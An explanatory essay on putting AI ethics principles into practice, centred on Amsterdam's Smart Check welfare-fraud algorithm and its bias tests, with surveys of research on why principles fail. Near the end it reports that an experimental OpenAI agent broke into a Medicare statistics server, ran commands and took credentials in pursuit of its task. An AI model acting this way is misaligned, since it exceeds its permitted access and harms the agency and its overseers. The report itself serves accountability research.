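Amsterdam's city government tried to find potential harms in advance, whereas X restricted Grok's editing feature only after users had made sexualised images on a huge scale. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a program for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. It tested the program for bias, published a description of it and consulted benefit recipients. In 2023 it ran a short trial on real applicants and then withdrew the program.

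### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam needed to avoid repeating a national scandal. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that in 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One of its risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The authorities suspended the benefits of parents the model selected and asked them for more evidence, often without explaining what was missing. They could treat a missing signature as fraud and demand large sums back at once. They also had to recover enough money to cover the operation's cost, which gave them a reason to keep pursuing parents whether or not the accusations were correct. Over six years they wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer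 Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the privacy regulator also fined the tax administration for using data on applicants' dual nationality. Amnesty International regards the model as one cause among several, including harsh rules and officials who did not act on warnings.

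### What the city built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and can refer suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home, which can delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that investigators would examine fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

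Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, analysed the Smart Check model with the city's help and explained how it worked in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics of an applicant, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid characteristics that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. It also chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic contributed to a score.

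The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that such data carry past biases into the model. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could wrongly predict that people in that group were more likely to cheat.

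The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights and described the project in the national Algorithm Register, under the entry *Researchworthiness*. Under the procedure in that entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third decided whether to grant the benefit. Staff were also trained not to trust the model too readily.

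### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city decided that wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups. It measured this by the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. The table gives Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model on this measure and three others.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
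|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The false positive rate and the false discovery rate correspond to the two measures in the COMPAS dispute, and a model usually cannot equalise both across groups.

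Amsterdam rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions and not enough on their effect on vulnerable groups. The city's written guidance, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), supports the choice. Its decision tree leads to the false positive share when an intervention can hurt people and the concern is for everyone in a group. But users must first answer the question "Do you trust the labels?", and those who don't reach a different kind of measure. The city had a reason to hesitate at that question, given what it had admitted about its labels.

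The chosen measure can also hide a difference that matters to applicants. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 applicants in one group have nothing worth investigating, compared with 800 of every 1,000 in another. If a model wrongly flags 80 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, the false positive share is 8% in both. But an applicant with nothing worth investigating has a 20% chance of being wrongly flagged in the first group and a 10% chance in the second.

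### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Since the model did not use nationality or gender, these differences must have come from other characteristics associated with them.

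The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied their bias.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 1,000 Western and 1,000 non-Western applicants, and investigators labelled 400 of the first group and 600 of the second as worth investigating. In a simple version of the method, the designer gives each case a weight that would bring both groups to 500:

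- Western applicants worth investigating count 500/400 = 1.25 times each, and non-Western ones 500/600 = 0.83 times.
- Western applicants not worth investigating count 500/600 = 0.83 times each, and non-Western ones 500/400 = 1.25 times.

In the weighted data, half of each group is now labelled worth investigating. A characteristic that is merely common among non-Western applicants no longer helps to predict the label, so the model is less likely to raise their scores because of it. The designer needs data on nationality to set the weights, even though the finished model does not use it.

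After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown. It also found that full-time parents, whom the first model already wrongly flagged more often than others, were now at a greater disadvantage. The city had not checked for bias against people with children.

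Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned it about this kind of problem. A model corrected for migrants as a whole might still treat migrant women unfairly, and one corrected for migrant women might still be unfair to those in certain neighbourhoods. Each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes bias harder to detect.

### The live pilot

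In 2023 the city used Smart Check on real applicants for about three months, from June to August according to Lighthouse or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation.

The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model led to more than the caseworkers' screening had, and the share of investigations that found a problem barely changed.

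Lighthouse attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. Cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applications, so too many ordinary applicants scored above 0.56. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Some of the difference between men and women may have been chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men (10%), a 22% difference would mean it had wrongly flagged about 98 of the women, a gap that could easily arise by chance. If it had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same 22% difference. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and a pilot this small could hardly have settled whether it was.

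De Koning and some colleagues wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. But in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with so much bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

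### The Participation Council's objection

The Participation Council had asked the city to stop much earlier. This 15-member advisory committee was made up of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented recipients' interests. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

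By the council's figure, about 48 of the pilot's 1,600 applicants would have been committing fraud. To find them, the city would also score about 1,550 people who were not, some of whom would face questions about their bank accounts or a home visit. This objection would remain even if the model's mistakes affected every group equally.

The city replied, reasonably, that it was looking for incorrect applications of all kinds, not only fraud, and that catching an error early can save an applicant from debt. Caseworkers were already reading every application. In the Algorithm Register, the city claimed that Smart Check would improve "proportionality" because better screening would lead to fewer needless investigations. It was comparing Smart Check with the existing process, while the council was asking whether so little fraud justified this kind of screening at all. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime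 council member, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this.

The council could advise the city but had no power to stop the project. Its advice led the city to reduce the number of characteristics in the model and remove age, but the city rejected its advice on whether to have a model at all. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because he thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Even the elected city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, felt that officials were informing the city council rather than asking it to decide.

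The City of Amsterdam's later *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* says that citizens' input can change the variables in an algorithm, but that the city will sometimes decide against what citizens want. It gives Smart Check as an example of participation and describes the council's input as "valuable", but doesn't mention that the council wanted the project stopped.

More bias testing could not have resolved the council's objection. A test of the false positive share compares groups, so a model would pass whether it wrongly flagged 2% or 60% of every group. The bias analysis published by the City of Amsterdam has eight steps, from choosing which sensitive characteristics to examine to reducing any bias, and none of them covers whether the city should score applicants in the first place. The *Fairness Handbook* does include the question "Why should we use an AI technology to solve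 this problem?", but it is addressed to the team building the model.

Passing a bias test does not settle whether an algorithm discriminates under the law either. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch report on algorithms and discrimination, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far statistical measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

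### What benefit recipients think of AI decisions

Consulting welfare recipients would matter less if officials could reliably predict what they want. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested whether people who do not claim benefits can predict the preferences of those who do. They ran three surveys with 3,249 participants in total. The first sampled 987 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, about a fifth of whom claimed benefits. The second sampled 1,462 British participants, split almost evenly between those who received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, and those who did not.

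In these two surveys, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more applications. In the American survey, for example, the AI decided one to six weeks sooner than the usual eight weeks, with 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, and others had to answer as someone from the other group would.

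Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept AI, by an average of 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 and 4.2 points respectively. British non-claimants made this mistake even though they earned a small bonus for each accurate prediction. British claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no error. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits in the past or knew current claimants. Telling participants that claimants could appeal to a human had no statistically significant effect on their preferences.

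In the third survey, 800 Americans, about half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This suggests that an agency could misjudge claimants by assuming they mainly want a quick answer.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, and many claimants and non-claimants would agree with each other. The surveys also asked about AI that makes decisions faster, whereas Amsterdam used Smart Check to choose whom to investigate. The results therefore do not show that Amsterdam's recipients were right to oppose it, or that most of them did. But they give the city a reason to ask recipients directly, since people tend to misjudge recipients' views even when they try to take a recipient's perspective.

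### Whether the project failed or the principles succeeded

De Zwart concludes that good practice could not have made Smart Check fair. He thinks the city applied every recommended tool to "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", namely judging people by data about past behaviour. IJmker worries that the many protocols hid political questions, such as when profiling is justified. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* supports part of this view. It describes a city that followed all the standard advice and still ended up with a biased and ineffective system.

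The pilot is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it may appear. One model, with a badly chosen threshold, failed one short trial, and a later version might have done better. De Zwart's main argument also does not depend on the result, because he objected before the pilot began and a successful pilot would not have resolved his objection.

A defender of principles can say that testing a system and withdrawing it when it fails is what principles are for. The city wanted Smart Check to be unbiased and to work better than caseworkers. It failed on both counts, and the city stopped using it after about 1,600 applications. Other governments have done much worse. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the Australian government continued Robodebt for more than two years after a tribunal ruled against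 its method. Even after the childcare scandal, the Dutch privacy regulator found that "very little has changed" and agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

This defence is convincing about the decision to stop, but the decision also depended on politics. The staff closest to the project wanted to continue, and Groot Wassink said that other parties would rightly have criticised him if he had defended such a biased model. An official under less scrutiny might have allowed another year of trials.

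Stopping Smart Check also did not make the process fair, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, found this hard to accept. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a single model can repeat the same mistake across every application, while caseworkers' mistakes vary. That is a reason to test both, but the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

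Chen also argues that progress takes trial and error, and that "you have to pay that cost". In the pilot, much of that burden fell on applicants whom the city investigated for no good reason. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop before the model had led to any investigations, but the city continued for another 20 months.

### The six findings

Amsterdam specified fairness in detail for Smart Check, tested the model for it and corrected the model, but the pilot still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. This suggests that more detailed principles are not enough to prevent breaches. The harm was probably small compared with that of the childcare scandal, because the pilot was short and an employee checked each flag before a full investigation.

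Smart Check also provides better evidence than the earlier cases that principles worked. The city looked for bias because it was committed to fairness, then stopped the project over what it found.

The city's version of the fairness principle did not cover the Participation Council's question about whether to screen people this way. Proportionality would have covered it, but that principle was unclear because the city and the council used the word for different comparisons. The city consulted recipients and changed the model in response, so it broke a principle of participation only if participation includes the power to refuse.

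The correction for nationality left parents worse off, so fairness to one group conflicted with fairness to another. Transparency also conflicted with privacy, since data protection law prevented the city from giving Lighthouse the records of individual applicants. Instead, Lighthouse wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse had to trust those totals, and when the city re-ran parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

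## Why organisations that adopt principles often do not act on them

Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check when it failed the city's own fairness test. Many organisations publish similar principles but do much less to act on them. Researchers disagree about why. Some blame the people who build AI systems, others blame their employers, and a few think the principles themselves are useless.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

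The most common AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this resemblance is falsely reassuring, because medicine has four supports for its principles that AI development lacks.

The first is a common aim and a duty to a client. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, and doctors owe patients a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the client's interests first. An AI developer, by contrast, may build a scoring program for an insurer, which then uses it on people the developer never meets. According to Mittelstadt, private companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders.

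Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was mainly about professional conduct and benefiting patients. Doctors later gave more weight to patients' autonomy, and scandals caused some of the largest changes in research ethics, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. The American Medical Association's code is now highly detailed, whereas the codes of the main computing associations are short and theoretical. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn whom their systems have harmed.

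The third support is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors seldom reason directly from "beneficence", because ethics committees, professional boards and hospital policies have already turned it into working rules. Mittelstadt adds that each step from a principle to a rule needs its own justification. The COMPAS dispute shows why: both sides accepted fairness as a principle but disagreed about what it required.

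The last is accountability. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest computing associations, can expel a member who breaks its code, but the member can still work as a programmer.

One objection is that hospitals also have budgets and drug companies also want profits. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to these aims. The reply is good, but it suggests that accountability matters more than the other three. If regulation can restrain a drug company, it might also restrain an AI company that has no professional tradition. Mittelstadt partly accepts this, saying that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to a law that gave companies clear duties to their users and to the people whose data they use.

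### Which supports exist in 2026

Legal accountability has changed the most since 2019. The EU and South Korea now have general AI laws, and companies that break the EU's ban on nudification tools face large fines. These laws regulate companies and their systems, but they do not adopt Mittelstadt's proposal to make AI development a licensed profession, starting with people who build high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police.

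There are also more methods for applying principles, including Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook*, but the city's pilot failed despite it. Software developers have started to write ethical rules for the AI agents that help them program. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao and Banyongrakkul, 2026) studied 40,079 instruction files for such agents from 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A sample of 702 ethics-related statements contained 30 kinds of ethical consideration, written as concrete rules. Most of the rules concerned the software's developers and maintainers, not its users or the wider public, and nobody has tested whether the agents follow them.

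AI now has its own scandals, which could eventually shape its professional norms as medical scandals shaped medicine's. Change has been slow, as the delay in Australia's reforms after Robodebt shows. The relationship between AI developers and the people their systems affect has probably changed least. The women in the photographs that Grok altered had no relationship with xAI resembling that of a patient with a doctor.

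### Whether reading a code changes decisions

If developers ignore principles because they have not read them, showing them a code should help. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with access to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

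Each participant then responded to 11 dilemmas by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. The dilemmas came from an earlier study, real news stories and questions that programmers had posted online. One resembled Volkswagen's Dieselgate scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code (43%) said they would build software to evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%). The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals.

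This does not prove that codes have no effect. With groups of this size, the professionals' answers to the Volkswagen dilemma are compatible with anything from a 13-point fall in willingness to a 24-point rise. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. Participants said what they would do, but they may act differently at work. Some may also have wanted a third option.

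Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) nevertheless cites the experiment as showing that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero". Mittelstadt draws a more careful conclusion from a wider review of research on professional behaviour. The review found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct, but that codes did have an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

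McNamara and colleagues also found that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Perhaps a known scandal influences people more than a principle does. But students who had followed the news may already have cared more about such issues.

A later experiment measured what engineers built. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine learning engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. Most were participants in a university training course, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups:

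- One received training data that represented the population well.
- One received biased data, in which some kinds of people were missing or too rare.
- One received the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- One received the biased data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting the problem.

Most of the bias in the predictions came from the data. The reminder made predictions more accurate mainly by making them less erratic, and did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. Better data helped partly because engineers who had it worked harder. An employer that wants less biased software may therefore achieve more by paying for good data than by sending its engineers a list of principles.

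Making developers use an ethical method may work better than giving them something to read. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, required project teams to use RESOLVEDD, a decision method from business ethics. The developers showed more responsibility even though they had not chosen to use it. *PerspectiveCoach* (2026) tested a program that guides developers through the concerns of marginalised users. The 18 professionals in the study imagined working for a large social media platform and then rated how useful the program was, but such ratings cannot show whether they would build anything differently at work.

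### Following a concern through an organisation

Experiments on individuals leave out most of what happens at work, where meetings, budgets and staff changes can prevent a concern from being acted on. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) studied this through 14 interviews with people who design, build or govern AI tools to combat human trafficking, including police officers, researchers, charity workers and commercial developers. Nearly everyone in this field wants to reduce exploitation, so indifference is a less plausible explanation for ethical failures here than in an ordinary technology company.

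Do-Ngoc and Carmel divide the path of a concern into four moments, which can overlap and repeat. The first is perception, when someone notices an ethical issue. One participant, a developer whose organisation runs a chatbot that gives information to possible victims of exploitation, saw any traceable data as a danger to users, because an abuser might be watching the screen. Another participant, an investigator who uses data from advertising networks and the dark web, saw traceable data as a way to find victims. If a woman writes to a support service from a phone that her trafficker checks, a saved conversation could get her beaten, but it could also help the police find her.

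Both participants could endorse a principle of privacy, but they understood it differently. The chatbot developer took it to mean not collecting the data, while the investigator took it to mean complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: "I only care about GDPR as I protect the data that I have."

People never got as far as weighing some concerns. When the interviewer asked another participant, who worked on data-driven investigations, whether their methods could lead to racial profiling, the participant apologised and had nothing to add. Do-Ngoc and Carmel infer that this person had not learned any way to think about the problem through investigative work. That is plausible, although one awkward answer could have other causes.

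The second moment is judgement, when people decide how much a concern matters. The investigator thought that protecting data at all costs hindered the cause, especially in cases of child trafficking. Another participant who worked with law enforcement accepted the benefits of linking personal data but thought that identifying individuals was much riskier, and considered the resulting limits on investigations "completely justified for human rights". Their disagreement shows that workplace alone does not determine judgement. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that the second participant's academic background influenced their view.

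The next step is to act, which takes power and resources as well as conviction. One team was developing a tool to screen workers for signs of exploitation. Frontline staff wanted it to store photographs to help them tell apart workers with similar names, but the team refused because this could endanger the workers. A researcher on the team said that working at a research institute had given them the "luxury of time". By contrast, a participant building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with its intended users, but the fellowship funding the work provided no money, contacts or authority for this. The participant lost motivation. Others left the responsibility to someone else. One developer said that ethics was a matter for whoever applied the technology, and the investigator left the final decision to the courts.

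The last moment is materialisation, or what people build and maintain. The chatbot has no user accounts and does not collect IP addresses, which can help to identify a user. It resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. The investigator's commitment to responsible AI became a routine of labelling data, checking it for bias and auditing its sources. These checks make evidence more reliable, but they do not address whether anyone should have collected it. Even a well-designed tool can disappear, and one participant described tools that nobody continued after staff left.

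### Why Do-Ngoc and Carmel reject the idea of a single gap

Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people partly work out what a principle means through practice. They object to the common description of a gap between principles and practice, which implies that an organisation knew what its principles required and then failed to do it. They also argue that many ethical choices look like technical ones. A developer who decides which features of an escort advertisement indicate trafficking may also be deciding which consensual sex workers the police will investigate. An ethics review held after that decision could easily miss it.

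Interviews with AI companies in Russia in early 2022 produced six cases in which practice changed how people understood a principle. In one, a company supplied facial recognition to a car showroom so that staff could greet returning customers. A salesman asked a man whether he was happy with the small car he had bought three months earlier. His wife, standing beside him, had known nothing about the car, which he had bought for his mistress. The company had not thought of these greetings as a breach of privacy, but its chief executive concluded afterwards that staff should not reveal so openly what they knew about a customer.

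Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, found similar difficulties at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They interviewed 21 scientists and engineers in 2021 about the eight principles the Australian government had published two years earlier. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews and human-centred values in only three. Participants described trade-offs that the principles do not settle. Some had chosen a slightly less accurate model because they could explain its predictions, and others worried that removing personal details from data would make a model less useful.

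Some CSIRO staff also lost control of their work after delivering it. One participant's team designed a system to make recommendations using criteria agreed with a client, but the client ignored the recommendations and used other criteria. Staff disagreed about who was responsible after delivery. One said that whether a system still worked in ten years was "not under our control", while another said a system's creators were as responsible as its users. The OECD's accountability principle does not settle this question either.

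This evidence supports Do-Ngoc and Carmel's view that a principle can lose its force at several points. The older picture of a gap between principle and practice still fits the participant with the fellowship, who knew what responsible development required but could not do it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on people's accounts of their own work. They did not observe that work or interview any survivors, so they could not check whether the chatbot's design had kept anyone safe.

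### Munn's criticism and the charge of ethics washing

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, makes a much stronger claim. He argues that AI principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless:

- They are meaningless because their terms can fit almost any plan. Even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable.
- They are isolated because the people who are supposed to apply them study and work in places that largely ignore ethics. Munn cites a review of 12 Australian university curricula that covered professional conduct but neglected the wider effects of technology on society.
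- They are toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI projects, but the council would have had no power to stop one.

Munn concludes that principles are dangerous as well as useless, because they take money and expertise away from better work. He would prefer a broader concern with justice, including who holds power over AI, and narrower work on accuracy, auditing and dataset documentation.

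The philosopher Björn Lundgren has defended ethical guidelines against criticism of this kind, and there are good answers to each of Munn's points. A vague principle can still rule some things out, as the principle of consent rules out a public tool that makes nude images of strangers without their consent. If a company's culture isolates its principles, that is a reason to change the culture. And a principle that can't enforce itself can still be useful, because it can lead to laws. The belief that theft is wrong helps to explain why countries have laws against theft. Similarly, the EU's ban on nudification tools gave legal force to a principle of consent that was already part of AI ethics.

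Munn's own alternatives also depend on principles. He says the narrower work aims for transparency and accountability, two of the most common principles in AI ethics documents. His claim about wasted resources would need evidence that the people who write principles would otherwise audit systems or draft laws. But he could fairly reply that outrage over Grok did more to bring about the EU's ban than years of published principles had.

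Munn also discusses ethics washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing" for using ethical commitments to protect a reputation or delay regulation without changing what the organisation does. Mittelstadt similarly argues that signing a voluntary code can bring a developer immediate trust without requiring it to give anything up. Ethics washing is hard to prove because it concerns motives, and a sincere company may also fail to act. A more practical test is whether a principle has ever led the organisation to give up something it wanted. Amsterdam has done this, but Google's council would have had no power to make Google do it.

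In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) report signs of ethics washing at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They analysed 424 articles that the company published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word. The articles from 2024 mentioned safety 687 times and ethics seven times. OpenAI's research publications used ethical terms more often, in 31 of 180 publications. Wilfley and colleagues argue that talk of safety favours technical experts and leaves out questions of justice.

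That may be true, but it is weak evidence of ethics washing, which usually involves too much talk about ethics. Safety is an ethical concern, and Jobin and colleagues counted it under the principle of avoiding harm. How often a company says "safety" or "ethics" does not show how much care it takes. To show ethics washing, researchers would have to compare OpenAI's words with its decisions, which Wilfley and colleagues leave to future research.

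### Failures of knowledge, authority and incentive

Organisations fail to act on principles for at least three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. One is a lack of knowledge, when nobody notices the problem or knows how to fix it. Teaching people more principles is unlikely to help much. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025) found that most survey respondents already rated their knowledge of ethical principles as moderate or good. These ratings do not show whether respondents would notice a problem, however, and an investigator who has never thought about profiling might give the same answer. The better remedy is to involve people who would notice, including those the system will affect, while developers are still choosing what to measure. Developers also need technical guidance they can follow, since most of the engineers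 in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment did not use the guidance they were given.

A failure of authority occurs when someone sees a problem but cannot do anything about it. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software practitioners, 123 of whom reported ethical issues in their own software. Only 61% of these felt that their employer valued their opinions on such issues, and about a quarter of those who answered a question about intervening said they could rarely or never do so. People who see ethical problems need time, money and the power to delay or stop a project. Consulting them is not enough, as Amsterdam's Participation Council found.

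In a failure of incentive, people know about the problem and could act, but acting would be against their own interests or their employer's. The Robodebt officials who ignored legal warnings were protecting a scheme that was supposed to save money. The remedy is to ensure that people and their employers lose more from a breach than from compliance. Koetz (2025), in research on business ethics, found that where colleagues behave unethically, rules are ineffective without a policy of punishment. Punishment can also backfire if the rules are unwritten or do not exist, so an organisation needs both written rules and punishment. The law can supply both from outside. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study of AI developers, found that regulation forced them to consider ethical issues and made them more aware of them.

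Several of these failures can occur together, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections to the emissions software with their managers but did not report it to the authorities. They already knew it was wrong, so an ethics course would have added little. A safe way to contact the regulator might have helped, as might the threat of punishment for managers who overruled them.

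## Using incidents to test principles

Interviews and experiments can show why people ignore a principle, but they seldom show whether following it would have prevented a particular harm. Incidents can provide better evidence, because an investigator can compare the decisions behind each one with what the principle required. Most research on AI incidents takes the easier approach of sorting them into categories and checking whether the categories resemble published principles.

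### A test in six steps

The procedure below is a synthesis, not an established method. It is meant to keep reviewers from just confirming what they already thought of principles.

1. Reconstruct the decisions from primary documents, such as emails, contracts and court records. Note who made each decision, when, and what they knew. News stories tend to merge months of decisions into a single failure, and early ones often contain errors.
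2. Take the principle's wording as it stood at the time. Organisations may rewrite their principles after a scandal, and a reviewer who used the new text would credit the principle with advice it did not yet contain.
3. Ask what that wording required at each decision, setting the outcome aside. A decision can be careless and end well, or careful and end badly.
4. Name the duty-bearer for each requirement. Otherwise the review may end by blaming "the system" or "the industry", and nobody in particular will have to change anything.
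5. Compare the case with a similar deployment that did no harm. If the people behind the harmless one made the same choices, those choices do not explain the harm by themselves.
6. Assign one or more of the six findings to each decision, after stating what facts would have led to a different one. Without this step, a defender of principles can attribute every failure to people who did not follow them, and a critic can attribute every failure to vague wording.

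Knowing the outcome can distort such a review in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable than it was, and a dated record of what people knew helps correct it. Outcome bias makes the same decision seem worse when it ends badly. To reduce it, a reviewer can give a colleague the case file with the outcome removed and ask what the principle required.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

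In June 2026 an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks of many steps by itself) broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had built the agent and was running it internally. The case is unusually well documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in Parliament, and OpenAI published its own account, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), much of which Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces. Together they give this sequence:

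- In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.
- On 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.
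- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach. The team was reviewing old training runs because of a separate incident in July, which involved the AI company Hugging Face.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the next afternoon, during a daily check.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed the flaw. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

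Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises press reports, counts 84 days between the breach and the email. This figure combines two problems. OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach for about 55 days, and OpenAI then knew about it for the remaining 29 without telling the agency.

### What the principles required

Several sets of principles applied in June 2026. The OECD's principles address all AI actors, and the one on safety and security covers a system's whole lifecycle, so it applies to an experimental model in training.

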